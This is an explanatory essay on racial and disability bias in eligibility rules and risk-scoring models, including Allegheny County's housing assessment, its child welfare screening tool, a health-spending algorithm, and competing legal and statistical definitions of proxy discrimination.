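In medicine, researchers can sometimes check an eligibility rule against what later happened to patients. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommends who should have yearly lung cancer scans. Its 2013 rule covered people aged 55 to 80 who had smoked at least 30 pack-years and still smoked or had quit within the past 15 years. A pack-year is a pack a day for one year, so smoking half a pack a day for 40 years is 20 pack-years.

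*Evaluation of USPSTF Lung Cancer Screening Guidelines Among African American Adult Smokers* (Aldrich et al., 2019) applied this rule to 48,364 current and former smokers in the southern United States. The rule covered 31 percent of the white smokers and 17 percent of the Black smokers. Black participants had smoked less, so lower risk might explain this gap. But among participants who later developed lung cancer, 56 percent of white patients and only 32 percent of Black patients had been eligible for screening. The median Black patient had smoked about 26 pack-years, below the cutoff, while the median white patient had smoked 48.

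In 2021 the Task Force lowered the starting age to 50 and the smoking requirement to 20 pack-years. Its models predicted that the share who qualified would rise by 107 percent among Black adults and 78 percent among white adults. Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Pack-Year Smoking History*, tested the new rule on the same group of southern smokers. They also tested a version that required 20 years of smoking instead of 20 pack-years, regardless of how many cigarettes a person smoked per day.

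| Share of lung cancer patients who would have qualified | Black | White | Black rate as a share of white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 rule | 32% | 56% | 57% |
| 2021 rule | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| 2021 rule, with 20 years of smoking instead of 20 pack-years | 85% | 82% | 104% |

The two studies selected slightly different participants, so the first row is not exactly comparable with the others. Still, the 2021 rule left a 16-point gap, and using a different measure of smoking removed it. None of these rules mentions race, but they differ in how well they identify future patients in each group.

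Looser rules also bring in more people who will never develop cancer and who may face false alarms and unnecessary procedures. Aldrich and colleagues found that lowering the cutoff to 20 pack-years would have raised the share of Black lung cancer patients who qualified from 32 to 49 percent, but would have reduced the share of cancer-free Black smokers correctly left out from 83 to 72 percent.

### Do the housing criteria track need?

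Defenders of the housing criteria can argue that a good rule should produce unequal pass rates if need is unequal. Someone who has a disability and has spent a year on the street is probably less able to find housing without help than someone who lost an apartment last month. If a larger share of white clients have a disability and have been homeless that long, a larger share of them should qualify.

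In some cases an agency also has no choice, as with the federal disability requirement for supportive housing. Preferences for veterans rest partly on a different idea, that the country owes them something for their service. Evidence about need cannot settle whether that is right, although it can show what the preference costs other people. (The Supreme Court's ruling on a Massachusetts preference for veterans comes up in a later section.)

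The claim about need can be tested for chronic homelessness and disability in much the same way as for the lung cancer rules. Researchers would take people who later died, went to jail or were hospitalized while still homeless, and check what share of each racial group had been eligible for housing. If the share was lower among Black people, the rule would be missing more of the need in that group.

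A second test would compare people close to the cutoff, such as those with 11 and 12 months of documented homelessness. They should be similar in most other ways, so differences in their later outcomes would mostly reflect the effect of qualifying. A larger benefit for Black clients at the cutoff would be a reason to relax the rule. This comparison would provide little evidence about people far from the cutoff, and it could be biased if caseworkers searched harder for a twelfth month of evidence for some clients than for others.

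The closest existing evidence to these tests comes from Los Angeles County. Schachner, Painter and Schmidt (2025) analyzed homelessness records from 2013 to 2019 in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Homelessness Risk and Housing First Supports’ Effectiveness*. In every age group, Black adults were more likely than white adults to return for services. Among people aged 55 and over, moving into supportive housing rather than a shelter was linked to a larger drop in returns for Black adults than for white adults.

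The researchers had expected differences in disability and other vulnerabilities to explain the larger drop, but their analysis did not support this. That weakens the case for relying on disability alone to identify who gains most from housing. But the study did not assign people to housing at random, and a return for services is an imperfect sign of need, because a person who gives up on the system and sleeps in a car does not count as a return.

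In a longer set of records, running to 2023, older Black adults were also more likely to receive supportive housing or rapid rehousing than otherwise similar white adults. Los Angeles uses the same federal definitions as Allegheny County, so those definitions do not by themselves determine which group receives more housing.

Allegheny County could run the first test with data it already has on which clients met each criterion, which of them it housed, and which later appeared in jail, hospital and shelter records.

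## Does the outcome being predicted matter more than the inputs?

In the best-documented case, the choice of outcome mattered a great deal. Researchers trained two race-blind health scores in the same way, one to predict spending and the other to predict illness. Black patients made up almost twice as large a share of the highest-risk group when the score predicted illness. Models learn from recorded events, and agencies record some people's needs more fully than others'. Allegheny County's jail, hospital and shelter records have this weakness too. The county trains the AHA on them and could also use them to test its eligibility rules.

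### How an accurate model can reproduce a gap in the records

Suppose a county wants to predict psychiatric crises, but its records contain only the crises that led to a hospital stay. Let p(x) be the true chance of a crisis for people with features x, whatever their race. Let a and b be the shares of crises in groups A and B that reach the records. A race-blind model trained on these records learns:

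predicted risk at x = p(x) × [a × P(A | x) + b × P(B | x)]

Here P(A | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to group A. The model never receives anyone's race, but if group B's crises are recorded less often, any feature common in group B will lower the prediction.

In this invented example, the two groups are the same size, the hospital records 80 percent of group A's crises and 50 percent of group B's, and the only feature is a person's neighborhood:

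| | Neighborhood 1 | Neighborhood 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of residents in group A | 80% | 20% |
| Residents who have a crisis | 40% | 40% |
| Residents with a recorded crisis, which is what the model predicts | 29.6% | 22.4% |

Everyone has the same risk, but the predictions average 28.2 percent for group A and 23.8 percent for group B. A developer who checked the predictions against the next year's records would find them correct in both neighborhoods.

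Better features would widen the gap. If they revealed everyone's group, the model would predict 32 percent for group A and 20 percent for group B, and its predictions would match the records more closely than before. If they revealed nothing about group, everyone would get 26 percent. The outcome therefore limits how large this kind of gap can be, and the features determine how much of it appears in the scores.

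Breaking the results down by race can mislead an auditor who trusts the records. In neighborhood 1, where everyone has a predicted risk of 29.6 percent, the records show a crisis for 32 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The score understates group B's actual risk, but the records make the score seem too high.

Features usually come from the same records as the outcome, so gaps in those records affect the inputs as well. If nobody recorded a client's last crisis, the model cannot use it to predict another.

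### A health score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The score uses age, sex and the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

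The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Comparing average scores would not have revealed a problem, since Black patients averaged the 52nd percentile of risk and white patients the 50th. The score also predicted spending about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

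The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection into the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness that no doctor has identified, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

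Spending did not reflect this difference because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations, including barriers to care such as transportation and inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors, and doctors' biases. Black patients had more emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits.

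The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which correcting the disparity raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swap used each patient's race and actual illnesses during the year, information unavailable to a race-blind score at the time of prediction. The figure therefore measures how unequal the selection was, and a retrained model should not be expected to match it.

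To see what retraining would do, Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models without race and tested them on patients they had held back. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of this group | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
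| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The illness model did find fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if the program is meant to save money. The researchers accept that predicting spending was a reasonable choice, but they also note that these programs mainly prevent sudden declines in health and do not reduce spending overall. An insurer and a doctor could disagree about which outcome to predict without either making a statistical mistake.

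Doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients but corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to an index of health and spending, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They kept the other features and still left out race.

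### What the AHA's outcomes leave out

All of the AHA's outcomes measure harm indirectly. The jail outcome depends on whom the police arrest, and the psychiatric outcome counts only inpatient care paid for by Medicaid.

For the 2025 update, Allegheny County DHS trained the psychiatric and emergency room models only on clients who had Medicaid in the year of their assessment. This was a sensible precaution against missing health records, and it left 13,673 of the 18,008 training assessments.

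Of the original assessments, 82 percent of those for Black clients and 79 percent of those for white clients remained, but only 99 of the 613 for people of other races did, or 16 percent. The county was reassured that the remaining clients resembled the full group, but that is true only for Black and white clients, the two largest racial groups. The two models are therefore based on very little evidence about clients of other races, although the county uses the models to score everyone.

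Even complete Medicaid data would show who received treatment, not who was ill. If Black clients get less hospital care than white clients who are equally ill, the two health outcomes will understate their need. The jail outcome could overstate it, because if the police arrest Black clients more readily for the same conduct, their scores will rise. The AHA's similar scores for Black and white clients could therefore reflect similar needs, or two errors that offset each other.

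Deaths are a better check, because officials normally record a death whether or not the person used public services. Of the clients who scored 8 to 10 on the previous version of the AHA, 4.5 percent died, compared with 4.4 percent of those who scored 8 to 10 on the new one. The county published these figures only for all races combined. It could compare the death rates of Black and white clients with equal scores, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness, but it would need many years of data because deaths are rare.

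### Giving future homelessness half the weight

The outcome added in 2025 is any shelter stay or contact with a street outreach team in the 12 months after the assessment. The county chose it because it had evidence that supportive housing and rapid rehousing almost eliminate future homelessness. If housing reduces a client's risk to nearly zero, the benefit is about as large as the original risk, so ranking people by that risk also ranks them by how much housing would help. This reasoning is weaker for jail and hospital stays, which housing may not prevent.

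The previous AHA predicted future homelessness poorly, with an AUC of 0.54 compared with 0.68 for the new version. Among clients scoring 8 to 10, the share who became homeless again rose from 41 to 56 percent, while the share who went to jail stayed at 28 percent.

The new outcome is worth up to 15 points, as much as the three original outcomes combined. Walter, who has 9 points from the original outcomes, would score 24 out of 30 if his long shelter history put him in the top risk group for homelessness. A woman with the same 9 points would score 12 if her predicted risk of homelessness were low, in groups 5 to 9.

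The share of women fell from 30 to 23 percent among single adults who score 10, and from 83 to 71 percent among families who score 7 to 10. The Black share of the top-scoring single adults hardly changed. The county thinks the new outcome likely caused the gender shift, because 38 percent of men and 26 percent of women were homeless again within a year. But it also changed the training data and the type of model, so the new outcome may not explain the whole shift.

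Women may also be less likely to appear in these records when they lose their housing. A woman who sleeps on a friend's couch or returns to a violent partner has no shelter stay and no outreach contact, so the county counts her as not homeless. The county cannot tell from its figures how much of the 12-point difference between men and women arises this way.

The racial mix would barely change if Black and white clients had similar recorded risks of homelessness, but the county did not publish those risks by race.

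### How public records affect a child welfare score

A long file can help a client get housing, but in child welfare it can lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Rhema Vaithianathan, who also led the AHA's development, created it with Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

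Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The recorded outcome is narrower, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes it as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. A judge's order is better evidence of danger than a neighbor's phone call. But a judge can order removal only if someone reports the family and the agency pursues the case, so the tool partly predicts what the agency will do.

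The features come from public systems such as Medicaid, mental health services, the jail and juvenile probation. The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, a summary of its audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, points out that the county has no records of privately paid health care. If two mothers both see a therapist for depression, one through Medicaid and the other through private insurance, only the first has a treatment history in the data.

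The full audit, ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, analyzed reports from 2010 to 2014 to see how a later version of the tool would have scored them. It counted a household as Black if at least one person on the report was Black. Several features record whether anyone in the household has ever had contact with a public system:

| Household has ever had a record of | Black households | Other households |
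|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for public benefits | 97% | 80% |
| Time in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |

These records never expire, so a family that received Medicaid for one year a decade ago has the same mark as one that receives it now. Eubanks (2018), an early critic of the tool, inferred from a county statement that receiving public services raised the score for 55 percent of families. The county had published the features, but Eubanks could not check the effect of each one because the county and its contractors would not release the weights.

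How the county presents the scores also contributes to the gap. When the ACLU scored children individually, Black children and other children received most scores at similar rates. But staff see a result based on the highest-scoring child in the household. Under the county's rules, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of others would have been labeled high risk. Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children, so family size does not explain the difference.

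### The dispute over disability features

Some of the same records reveal disabilities. In *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, Ho and Burke (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the AFST had at times used disability payments and diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. They also reported that the US Justice Department was examining the tool after complaints that it could discriminate against disabled parents.

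In the version the ACLU audited, one feature recorded whether the person accused of neglect had any history with public behavioral health services. The auditors found that among people whose other features were identical, those with such a history scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Retraining the model without behavioral health data, juvenile probation data and all the "ever" features lowered its AUC by less than 0.01, so the tool would have been nearly as accurate by that measure without them.

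Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability at the University of Minnesota, told Ho and Burke that using such features means judging parents on characteristics they cannot change instead of on their behavior. The tool's developers left the reply to the county, which said that disability data are "predictive of the outcomes" and that disabled parents may need more support. The county also said it had updated the tool several times, sometimes removing disability features.

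The first part of this reply assumes that the outcome is sound. If investigators are quicker to remove children from disabled parents than from other parents whose children are in equal danger, disability will predict removal for that reason alone. The second part is weakened by the fact that a high score can lead to an investigation and eventually to foster care, as well as to offers of help.

A tool trained on removals may still identify children in danger. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites an experiment by Grimon and Mills in another child protection system that randomized whether staff saw a risk score. Fewer children went to the hospital with injuries when staff could see the score. Hospital injuries don't depend on the agency's decisions in the way removals do, so this result is better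 evidence than accuracy at predicting removal. The experiment doesn't show whether the AFST overstates the risk in disabled parents' homes.

### What caseworkers do with the scores

A biased score has little effect if staff ignore it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyzes recordings of staff meetings about 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect in Douglas County, Colorado. The county uses a similar tool from the same Auckland center, and it randomly assigned some teams to see the score after their initial discussion.

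Caseworkers welcomed scores that agreed with their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for faults in the tool. They changed their decision only twice. After seeing scores of 16 and 20, they looked further into reports they had planned to dismiss. The study found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions.

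The caseworkers objected that families with a long history of government contact got inflated scores. The tool did not use the details of the new report, and they thought that families without such a history scored low however serious the report was. In one case, a mother had injured her child, and a caseworker guessed that the score "would be a 1" if the family had no earlier records.

Douglas County had just introduced the tool, and the staff knew that researchers were recording them, so other agencies may respond differently. The AFST also has more influence on decisions in Allegheny County, where the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default.

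Rittenhouse and colleagues found that this changed decisions. Before the AFST, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-scoring reports. It also narrowed the racial gap in home removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48 percent. To check the second result, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because state law requires the county to investigate them whatever the score.

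Two of the three researchers developed the tool, but the finding is plausible. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that similar tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1 percent, a reduction concentrated among lower-risk, Black and Hispanic children.

The ACLU's results are compatible with this because the auditors compared Black households with others under the tool's rules, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. A score built on uneven records can still narrow a gap if staff treated families even less equally without it. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report fewer wrong decisions for both Black and white children, but they judge decisions by whether the child was later removed. If the agency removes Black children more readily than white children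 in equal danger, that measure has the same bias as the outcome the tool predicts.

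## When is a correlated feature a proxy for race?

Most definitions of a proxy for race require more than a correlation with race, but they differ on what else is required. Statistical definitions depend on whether a model uses the racial information in the feature. Causal definitions depend on how the feature came to be connected with race, or why it predicts the outcome. In Allegheny County, disability, chronic homelessness and veteran status are at most very weak proxies for race on the statistical definitions, but their status on the causal definitions is open to dispute. Zip code is a stronger candidate, though whether it counts as a proxy still depends on how a model uses it.

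### Is correlation enough?

The loosest definition treats any feature that correlates with race as a proxy. Tschantz objects that almost every feature would then qualify, at least weakly. Correlations also depend on which people an auditor studies, so an auditor could go "proxy fishing" for a group in which a feature correlates with race. Tschantz imagines a feature that correlates strongly with a protected trait in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia as a whole. If employers use a hiring model with that feature across the country, but mostly in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation counts.

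A strong correlation with race may not make a feature a proxy for race. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but it predicts sickle cell anemia because it detects the cause of the disease. Tschantz finds it odd to call the test a proxy for race. An earlier definition by Kraemer and colleagues avoids doing so by counting a feature as a proxy only if race is more strongly associated with the outcome than the feature is.

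### Testing the steps inside a model

Datta and colleagues, who look inside a model for an input or step that both reveals race and affects the decision, give a formula for each half of their test. Let C be the result of one step, such as whether an applicant's zip code is on a certain list. Its association with race, R, is:

d(C, R) = 1 − [H(C | R) + H(R | C)] / H(C, R)

H(C, R), the entropy of the pair, measures in bits how uncertain their values are. H(C | R) is the uncertainty about C that remains once you know R. The association is 1 if each variable exactly determines the other, and 0 if they are independent.

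The measure is high only when each variable predicts the other, so it gives detailed features a low value. Tschantz notes that in a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, a person's sex can be inferred from their locker number, but not the reverse. Similarly, if a city had 100 zip codes of equal size, half of them all white and half all Black, the association between zip code and race would be only 0.15. But if a model sorted the zip codes into those two halves, the output of that step would have an association of 1 with race.

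To measure a step's influence, Datta and colleagues pick two people at random and replace the first person's value for that step with the second person's, keeping the rest of the first person's file the same. The influence is the probability that this replacement changes the decision. A model has proxy use if any step has an association with race of at least ε and an influence of at least δ, where the analyst chooses both thresholds.

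Suppose a housing program has equal numbers of Black and white applicants. It serves people who are chronically homeless and whose last address was in the north of the city. Among the applicants, 38.6 percent of white people and 35.4 percent of Black people are chronically homeless, the same rates as among Allegheny County's clients after the AHA's launch. Eighty percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants had their last address in the north. Within each race, address and chronic homelessness are unrelated.

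Someone who knows an applicant's address still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the applicant's race, and someone who knows the race has the same uncertainty about the address. Race and address together have 1.72 bits of uncertainty, so the association between them is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72)/1.72, or about 0.16. Swapping the applicant's address with another person's changes the decision only if the applicant is chronically homeless (37 percent of cases) and the other person comes from the other part of the city (50 percent). The influence of address on the decision is 0.37 × 0.5, or about 0.19.

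| Step in the model | Association with race | Influence | Proxy use at ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last address in the north | 0.16 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Chronically homeless | 0.0004 | 0.23 | No |
| Final decision | 0.04 | 0.31 | No |

The test flags the address but not chronic homelessness, even though chronic homelessness has slightly more influence. It also does not flag the final decision, although the program serves 31 percent of white applicants and 7 percent of Black applicants. An analyst who applied the same threshold only to the program's decisions would therefore miss a more than fourfold disparity.

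Allegheny County's actual figures imply associations with race of about 0.0016 for disability and 0.0004 each for chronic homelessness and veteran status, assuming equal numbers of Black and white clients. In a credit model that Datta and colleagues tested, unemployment had an association of 0.020 with gender. The associations for the three criteria are all much weaker, so on this definition none is a meaningful proxy for race by itself.

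Combinations of features are harder to rule out as proxies. In a model that adds up its features, any partial sum could be the proxy, and the 25 features in the AHA's first emergency room model can form more than 33 million such sums. The method can also miss a proxy spread over many weak, separate steps. And because the method examines how a program is written, someone can hide a proxy by rewriting the program. Datta and colleagues accept this dependence on the code because they proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four basic requirements at once.

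The test also doesn't determine whether using a proxy is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to a "normative judgment oracle", their term for human experts who review each flagged step. They suggest, for example, that a lender may have a legitimate reason to consider unemployment.

### How race affects the feature

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy by its causes. Race must influence the feature, directly or through other things, and the people building the model must "choose to label" it a proxy because they think it should not affect the result. A score S then avoids proxy discrimination based on a feature V if, for any two values v and v′:

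P(S | do(V = v)) = P(S | do(V = v′))

The notation do(V = v) means setting V to v for everyone, whatever its value would otherwise have been. For example, a score discriminates by neighborhood if moving everyone from the south of a city to the north would change the distribution of scores.

Deleting a proxy from a score does not always remove its effect. Suppose outreach workers visit the north more often, so living there adds three months to a person's documented time homeless. Let V = 1 for people in the north, let M be their documented months, and let the score be S = aV + bM. Moving someone north then raises the score by a + 3b. Dropping V removes a but leaves 3b. To cancel the whole effect, the designer has to keep V and set a = −3b, which gives S = b(M − 3V). This score subtracts three months from the documented total of everyone in the north.

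Kilbertus and colleagues also describe resolving variables, which are influenced by race or sex in a way that people accept as fair. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. Department choice is a resolving variable for anyone who accepts it as a fair basis for the difference.

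An agency that regards the housing criteria as measures of need or service will call them resolving, and a critic who regards them as products of discrimination will call them proxies. If landlords reject Black tenants more often, race influences how long people stay homeless. Unequal medical care could influence who becomes disabled, and race may affect who enlists in the military. Race also influences zip code, through segregation, but zip code is harder to justify as a measure of need.

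More data cannot settle this dispute about labels, and may not settle the causal question either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that two causal models can produce identical data even when race influences the score only through a resolving variable in one model and at least partly by another route in the other.

Other critics doubt that it makes sense to treat race as a cause, because nobody can change a person's race in an experiment. Some philosophers and social scientists add that race is not a separate attribute that could change while the rest of a person's life stayed the same. As Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) report in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, defenders reply that auditors who use causal analysis at least have to state which cause they mean. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of the problem by intervening on the proxy, such as a name or a neighborhood, but they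 still have to assume that race influences it.

Tschantz objects that a feature can stand in for a trait without being caused by it. An employer that wants to avoid high health care costs could ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness indicates low costs because good health leads to both.

### Why the feature predicts

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful, at least in part, because it does so. Redlining is an intentional example, since the lender wants to exclude Black customers. A model can discriminate by proxy unintentionally if a feature helps it predict only because the feature reveals a protected trait.

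Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the genetic variants that the tests look for. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk and probably not for race, even though the higher prices fall mainly on Black customers. In *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, Prince (2020) gives an example of a feature that would be a proxy for race, in which an insurer uses customers' Facebook likes to predict death and the likes are predictive because they reveal race.

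Under this definition, one can test whether a feature is a proxy by adding the protected trait to the model and checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome. In the first example, membership in the Facebook group would stop predicting claims once the model included genetic risk, but would predict them just as well if the model included race.

The omitted-variable formula gives the size of the effect such a test could find for the housing criteria. Suppose race changed the risk of harm by 10 percentage points among people who are alike on a given feature. With Allegheny County's rates, leaving race out of a model with only that feature would change the feature's weight by about 0.3 points for chronic homelessness, 0.5 for veteran status and 1.0 for disability. For the north–south address in the invented program, the change would be 6 points. The housing criteria differ too little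 by race to substitute much for race in a prediction.

The test has a weakness when a feature and the protected trait carry the same information. Tschantz notes that some methods then give each half the weight. An auditor would conclude that either one was a proxy for the other, depending on which came first.

Eligibility rules are harder to judge because no model selected them for their accuracy, so one must ask why an agency finds them useful. If chronic homelessness predicts later harm equally well among Black and white clients, its usefulness does not come from race. Prince and Schwarcz also require that proxy discrimination harm the protected group. A preference for veterans could therefore be proxy discrimination against Black clients nationally, but not in Allegheny County, where it favors them.

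### When proxy use counts as direct discrimination

Weerts and colleagues argue that using some proxies is direct discrimination under European Union law, which means treating someone less favorably because of a protected trait. An organization can often defend indirect discrimination by showing it had a good reason, but that defense is almost never available for direct discrimination.

The argument applies when a criterion is "inextricably linked" to the trait and significantly influences the result. European courts have not drawn a clear line. British judges have required that everyone the criterion disadvantages has the trait. In one case, a council let people into its swimming pool for free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Some men got in free, but everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man. The EU's court has been somewhat more flexible.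 Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that the criterion must apply to a person because of the trait, and that a correlation is not enough.

In US census data, 19,715 of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are male, so a model that used this category would almost certainly be using sex. All 23 people from Laos in the data are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but the EU's court has held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin.

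The housing criteria fall far short of this standard for race. A chronic-homelessness rule excludes 61 percent of white clients in Allegheny County as well as 65 percent of Black clients. Even a rule based on a zip code in a heavily Black area would not meet the British test if it also disadvantaged the area's white residents. But everyone who receives disability payments has a disability, so a child welfare score that rises because a parent receives them would come much closer to direct discrimination by disability. The AFST's score may at times have done this, although EU law does not apply in Pennsylvania.

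### Where the verdicts differ

| Definition | Disability, chronic homelessness and veteran status in Allegheny County | Zip code in a segregated city | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any correlation with race | Yes, but very weakly | Yes | Rates by race among the people the agency scores |
| Datta and colleagues | No, taken one at a time | Yes, if the model groups zip codes along racial lines and the grouping affects decisions | The model's code, race data and the thresholds |
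| Kilbertus and colleagues | Disputed | Probably | How race influences the feature, and whether people accept that influence |
| Prince and Schwarcz | Probably not | Depends on why it predicts | Whether the feature still predicts when the model includes race, and whom it harms |
| Weerts and colleagues | No | Usually not | Whether the feature applies to people because of their race |

Definitions of a proxy differ most in how they classify zip code. If zip code predicts hospital stays because people in some areas live far from a clinic, and it predicts them equally well once race is added to the model, Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for race. Datta and colleagues' test could still flag it if those areas were mostly Black. An agency could settle that disagreement by replacing zip code with distance to the nearest clinic and checking whether the predictions got worse.

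### Comparing whole models

Since some correlation with race is unavoidable, *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes comparing models instead of banning features. Under this proposal, if two models achieve the same goal equally well, an organization should use the one with less "total proxy power", which is roughly the sum of each feature's correlation with race multiplied by its importance to the prediction. In Fagan's example, a model based on credit scores and one based on details such as a customer's device and email provider both predict loan repayment with 95 percent accuracy. The first model's proxy power for race is 0.08 and the second's is 0.05, so the lender should use the second.

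Fagan also suggests a simpler measure based on R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. If adding race raises a model's R² from 65 to 70 percent, its proxy power is 5 percent. Lawmakers could eventually set a cap, perhaps at 5 percent, and ignore differences between models below it as too small to measure reliably.

One of Fagan's own examples reveals a serious flaw in the R² measure. A bank predicts loan defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, which together explain all of the variation. When the bank adds marital status, that variable explains everything and the other two explain nothing, which shows that they were proxies for it. But R² was already 100 percent and does not rise, so by this measure a model made entirely of proxies has no proxy power. The rise in R² shows what race adds to the features, and the better the features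 stand in for race, the less race adds. Fagan warns that the measure does not suit every case, but a cap based on it would pass the models that reconstruct race most completely. Checking how much the features' weights change when race enters the model would avoid this mistake.

The broader idea of comparing models is sound, but the comparison needs a fixed goal. Lenders want repayment, which is easy to measure. Allegheny County changed its goal in 2025 when it gave future homelessness half the weight, so comparing the proxy power of the old and new AHA would not compare two ways to achieve the same goal. The measure would also overlook eligibility rules that staff apply after scoring. And reducing proxy power for one group can increase it for another. Fagan imagines an employer whose model, if it considers military history, recommends equal numbers of men and women but fewer Native Americans.

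### Valid measures that carry disadvantage

A feature can measure need accurately and still reflect discrimination. If landlords' prejudice keeps Black people homeless for longer, the extra months are a result of discrimination and also a real hardship. Prince and Schwarcz's test would probably not treat length of homelessness as a proxy for race, because a long time on the street predicts harm for people of any race. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition would require the agency to decide whether the discrimination or the hardship matters more.

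An agency may have good reason to keep a feature that is a proxy for race. In housing, counting those extra months moves Black clients up the list, and ignoring the months would add to the harm the landlords did. A jail record can help someone get housing but count against their family in child welfare, so an agency cannot tell from the record's correlation with race whether using it does harm.

The agency would learn more by checking whether the feature means the same thing for each group. If Black and white clients with twelve documented months of homelessness later suffer similar harm, the count measures need about equally well for both groups. If the Black clients suffer more, outreach workers may have missed some of their time on the street. In that case, the agency would do better to correct the count than to delete it.

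## Does it help to delete correlated features, or to let the model use race?

Deleting race narrows the gap when a model would otherwise count race against a group. Deleting features correlated with race is less reliable, because it can widen the gap or make the score nearly useless. In a test on New York City court records, deleting race roughly halved the racial gap in release rates, and handling the correlated features more carefully narrowed it only a little more.

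An agency has four main options, which differ in whether developers use race to estimate the model's weights and whether they use it to score each person.

| Remedy | Race used to estimate weights | Race used to score people | Features that correlate with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete race only | No | No | Kept |
| Delete race and its correlates | No | No | Deleted |
| Estimate with race, then score everyone as if race were the same | Yes | No | Kept |
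| Use race openly in scores or cutoffs | Yes | Yes | Kept |

### Estimating with race, then ignoring it

Unemployment offices have long removed race from their models but kept features that may correlate with it. Coffey Communications' *Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services Evaluation of State Worker Profiling Models* (2007) explains that a 1993 law requires US states to rank people who claim unemployment benefits by how likely they are to use them up. The states then refer people to job-search services. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Statistical modeling process* lets the state's model use education, job tenure and the local unemployment rate, but not race, age, gender or disability, though education and job tenure may still correlate with all four.

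Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, used data from this system to illustrate an alternative. The developer first fits the model with race included:

Y = a + bX + cR

The developer then scores everyone with the same value of R, usually its average in the population, written R̄:

score = a + bX + cR̄

Race now adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot affect the ranking. The weight on X is b, without the extra weight X would get if the developer left race out from the start. Žliobaitė recommended the same correction for the ten-worker salary example. If the model is not a simple sum, the developer can calculate each person's score once for each race and average the results.

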